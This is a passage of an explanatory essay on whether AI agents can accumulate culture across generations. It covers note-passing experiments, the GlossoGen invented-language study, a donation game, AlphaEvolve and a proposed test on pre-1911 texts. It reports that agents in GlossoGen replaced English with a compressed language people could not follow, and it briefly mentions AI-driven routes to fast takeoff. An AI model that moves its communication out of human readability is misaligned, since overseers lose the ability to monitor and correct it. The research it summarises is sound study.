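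Researchers have tried to reproduce cultural accumulation with artificial agents. Bhoopchand and colleagues (2023) trained agents in a simulated world to follow an expert who visited coloured spheres in the correct order. The agents could repeat the route after the expert had gone. Cook and colleagues (2024) let several generations of agents learn from their predecessors as well as by trial and error. These agents outperformed others that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. Both experiments used simple tasks and agents that started without language.

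Later experiments used language models, which can leave written advice. Many of these experiments follow a study by Tessler and colleagues (2021), in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each person had two lives and left a message for the next player. The chains improved almost as fast as individuals with unlimited lives.

*Language and Experience* (2025) describes a similar experiment with ten generations of artificial agents and ten games. The first generation mastered two of the games. Scores in the other eight rose over the generations, although in two of these a later generation sometimes did worse than an earlier one. In one of those two games, a single wrong push could make a level impossible to finish, even for an agent that knew the rules.

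*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measures how much of what agents have learned is lost when they pass it on. The tests use 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and an agent has to discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. Because the names are invented, models can't recall anything useful from their training. Scores run from 0 to 5. Agents almost always succeed if they first read a correct statement of the rules, which fits in 300 characters.

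Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models gained less from experience in the chain than as a single agent, by between 19 and 48 percent. For four of the models, eight generations gained about as much as one agent did in four lives.

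To find the cause, Liu changed what the agents could see. The table gives the results for one OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten worlds where it lost most.

| What each new agent received | Average score in lives 5 to 8 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note based on the full record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Its own memory, because one agent played every life | 4.24 |

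Changing agents caused no loss, since a new agent with the full record did as well as one that had lived through everything. Most of the loss, 1.82 of 2.59 points, came from basing each note on the previous note. Some rules become clear only when an agent compares several lives. An agent that has seen only one life doesn't know which details matter, so it leaves them out of its note and nobody can recover them.

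The notes were much better at preserving rules than at adding them. If one note stated a rule correctly, the next did so 89 percent of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14 percent of the time. Ignoring the few rules that notes stated wrongly, the correct share *p* stops rising when losses equal gains:

0.11 × *p* = 0.14 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.56.

The real notes levelled off at about 50 percent. The earlier model of culture has this kind of limit when *r* + *b* is below one.

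People without writing could have faced a similar problem. Someone may need to compare many harvests to discover which seeds do best in dry years, and few people remember every harvest in detail. But human generations overlap for decades, so a child can ask questions and watch an adult work, which conveys far more than a 300-character note. Tessler's human chains lost little, although Liu's tasks were different and may have been harder to pass on.

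Developers can remedy this fairly simply in AI systems by saving the full record and letting each agent consult it when writing a summary. Karpathy's scratchpad would work much better if models could consult this record than if they kept rewriting their own summaries.

### Invented languages and shared strategies

Other experiments test whether agents can create something worth passing on. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to treat an imaginary alien. One could see its symptoms and the other knew the treatments, so they had to communicate. Each character they sent used one second of the available time.

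The researchers ran the task 120 times with three leading models. When the agents had only 150 seconds and could discuss their performance between rounds, they often replaced English with a compressed language that people couldn't follow. The agents could also form and understand new expressions in it. Weaker models failed to invent a language under the same conditions.

Newcomers then saw earlier messages and the actions that went with them, but not the discussions in which the agents had agreed on meanings. They still learned the language, even those running on the weaker models. As with Sequoyah's script, learning the system was much easier than inventing it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues concluded that current models have the potential for cumulative culture. The result is evidence only of potential, because passing a language to a newcomer doesn't show that later generations will keep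 improving it.

Populations of agents can also get worse. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents played a game where they could donate to one another. The more successful half survived each round and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed inconsistently among those using Gemini 1.5 and fell among those using GPT-4o. All three models are now old, and the experiment couldn't separate the effects of selection from any tendency of the models to change their strategies in one direction.

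*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) describes a design with all three of Byrnes's ingredients. Agents propose solutions to problems slightly beyond their current ability, the best solutions enter a shared memory, and the agents then train on that memory. This training changes the agents' connection strengths, so the lessons persist beyond the context window. An external regulator still controls the updates, so the agents don't rely entirely on their own judgement.

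### Going beyond inherited knowledge

A system can use culture very well without adding to it. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, pointed out that the model had found the solutions in existing papers he hadn't known about. Finding them was useful, but the solutions were already part of human culture.

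AI systems have also produced new results. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to computer programs. Another program scores each version, and a database keeps good ones for the models to build on. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969.

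AlphaEvolve has everything on Byrnes's list, at least for problems that a computer can score. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only repeat what people have written. But people wrote the scoring program that does the selecting, so AlphaEvolve is weaker evidence about fields where nobody can write such a program.

In January 2026 AI systems proved a statement about factorials from Bloom's list, with little human help. One system wrote the argument and another put it into a form a computer could check. AI systems have produced many more proofs since then. A computer can check that a proof is valid, but finding out whether the result is new takes a search of the literature, and mathematicians have to judge whether it is important.

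Developers already use AI systems to write code for later ones, so Pope's first route to a fast takeoff has clearly begun. It is harder to establish how much this adds. An AI system that writes most of a program may be carrying out someone else's idea, and outsiders can rarely check how a company divides the credit between people and AI.

### Copying without dying

Patel gave Henrich several reasons to expect AI systems to be much better than people at accumulating culture. Patel pointed out that developers can copy everything a model knows, that models might exchange information without words, and that their population can grow as large as the available computers allow. If a company of AI workers did well, someone could copy the whole company a thousand times.

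Henrich agreed that AI could greatly enlarge the collective brain, but he worried that exact copying might remove some sources of invention. Many inventions began as mistakes in copying. Research on Silicon Valley suggests that chance meetings matter too, since companies there cite each other's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops. Wars, epidemics and bad weather have also forced societies to try new things. A population of very similar AI systems might have too little variety, and a successful AI company might fail ten years later because the world had changed.

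Henrich's own formula makes the worry more exact. With perfect copying, the loss α is zero, and the improvement in one generation becomes

Δ*z* = β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill would then never decline, and larger populations would still improve faster. But if identical learners all did the same thing, the variation β would be zero too, and a million of them would make no more progress than one. In practice, copies of a language model give varied answers because developers build in some randomness, and developers can also give them different tasks or training. Henrich accepted that keeping many variants might solve the problem.

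AI systems also don't have to die. *Time Without Death* (2026) contrasts human generations, which lose whatever they don't record or teach, with self-improving AI systems that keep every earlier version. But it notes that neural networks can lose old skills when they learn new ones, and that models can get worse when repeatedly trained on their own output. Keeping earlier versions protects against these losses only if someone goes back to them.

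Starting from human text may also have a drawback. Karpathy told Patel that models rely too heavily on memorised knowledge and do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet. He wanted researchers to remove some of it while keeping what he called the "cognitive core", the general methods of solving problems. If he is right, the knowledge that lets AI systems skip the human delay also makes it harder for them to handle unfamiliar problems.

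### A test using old texts

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a way to test whether AI systems can make great discoveries. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

With some additions, this test could help to separate the three predictions. If Cannell is right, larger models should come steadily closer to the theory. If Ruthenis is right, models with today's architecture should stall, however large they are. To test Karpathy's view, researchers could compare two groups of models with the same total computation, one that can build up a shared library and one in which each model works alone. If a lack of culture holds models back, the first group should get much further.

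The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a leading model, so a failure might only show that the model had too little to learn from. A success would be suspect if the training text included later knowledge, such as from a modern editor's introduction or a wrongly dated book. Einstein also had help from a friend who knew the right mathematics, which is one reason to test groups of models as well as single ones.

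Researchers have begun to build suitable models. The Ranke-4B project, based at the University of Zurich, has trained models on texts from before dates such as 1913 to study how people in the past wrote and thought. Each model has 4 billion adjustable connection strengths, which is few by current standards, so if one failed to discover relativity, that would be almost no evidence about what larger models could do.

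Tests in invented worlds avoid contamination from later knowledge, because no book contains the rules. In Liu's experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 2.21 points out of 5 in a single life with no information. When it could remember earlier lives, it averaged 4.57 in the later ones, close to the 4.99 it scored when told the rules. It had therefore worked out for itself most of what it needed. But these rules are short, and an agent can test a guess within a few moves, whereas astronomers had to wait four years for an eclipse to test Einstein's prediction about starlight.
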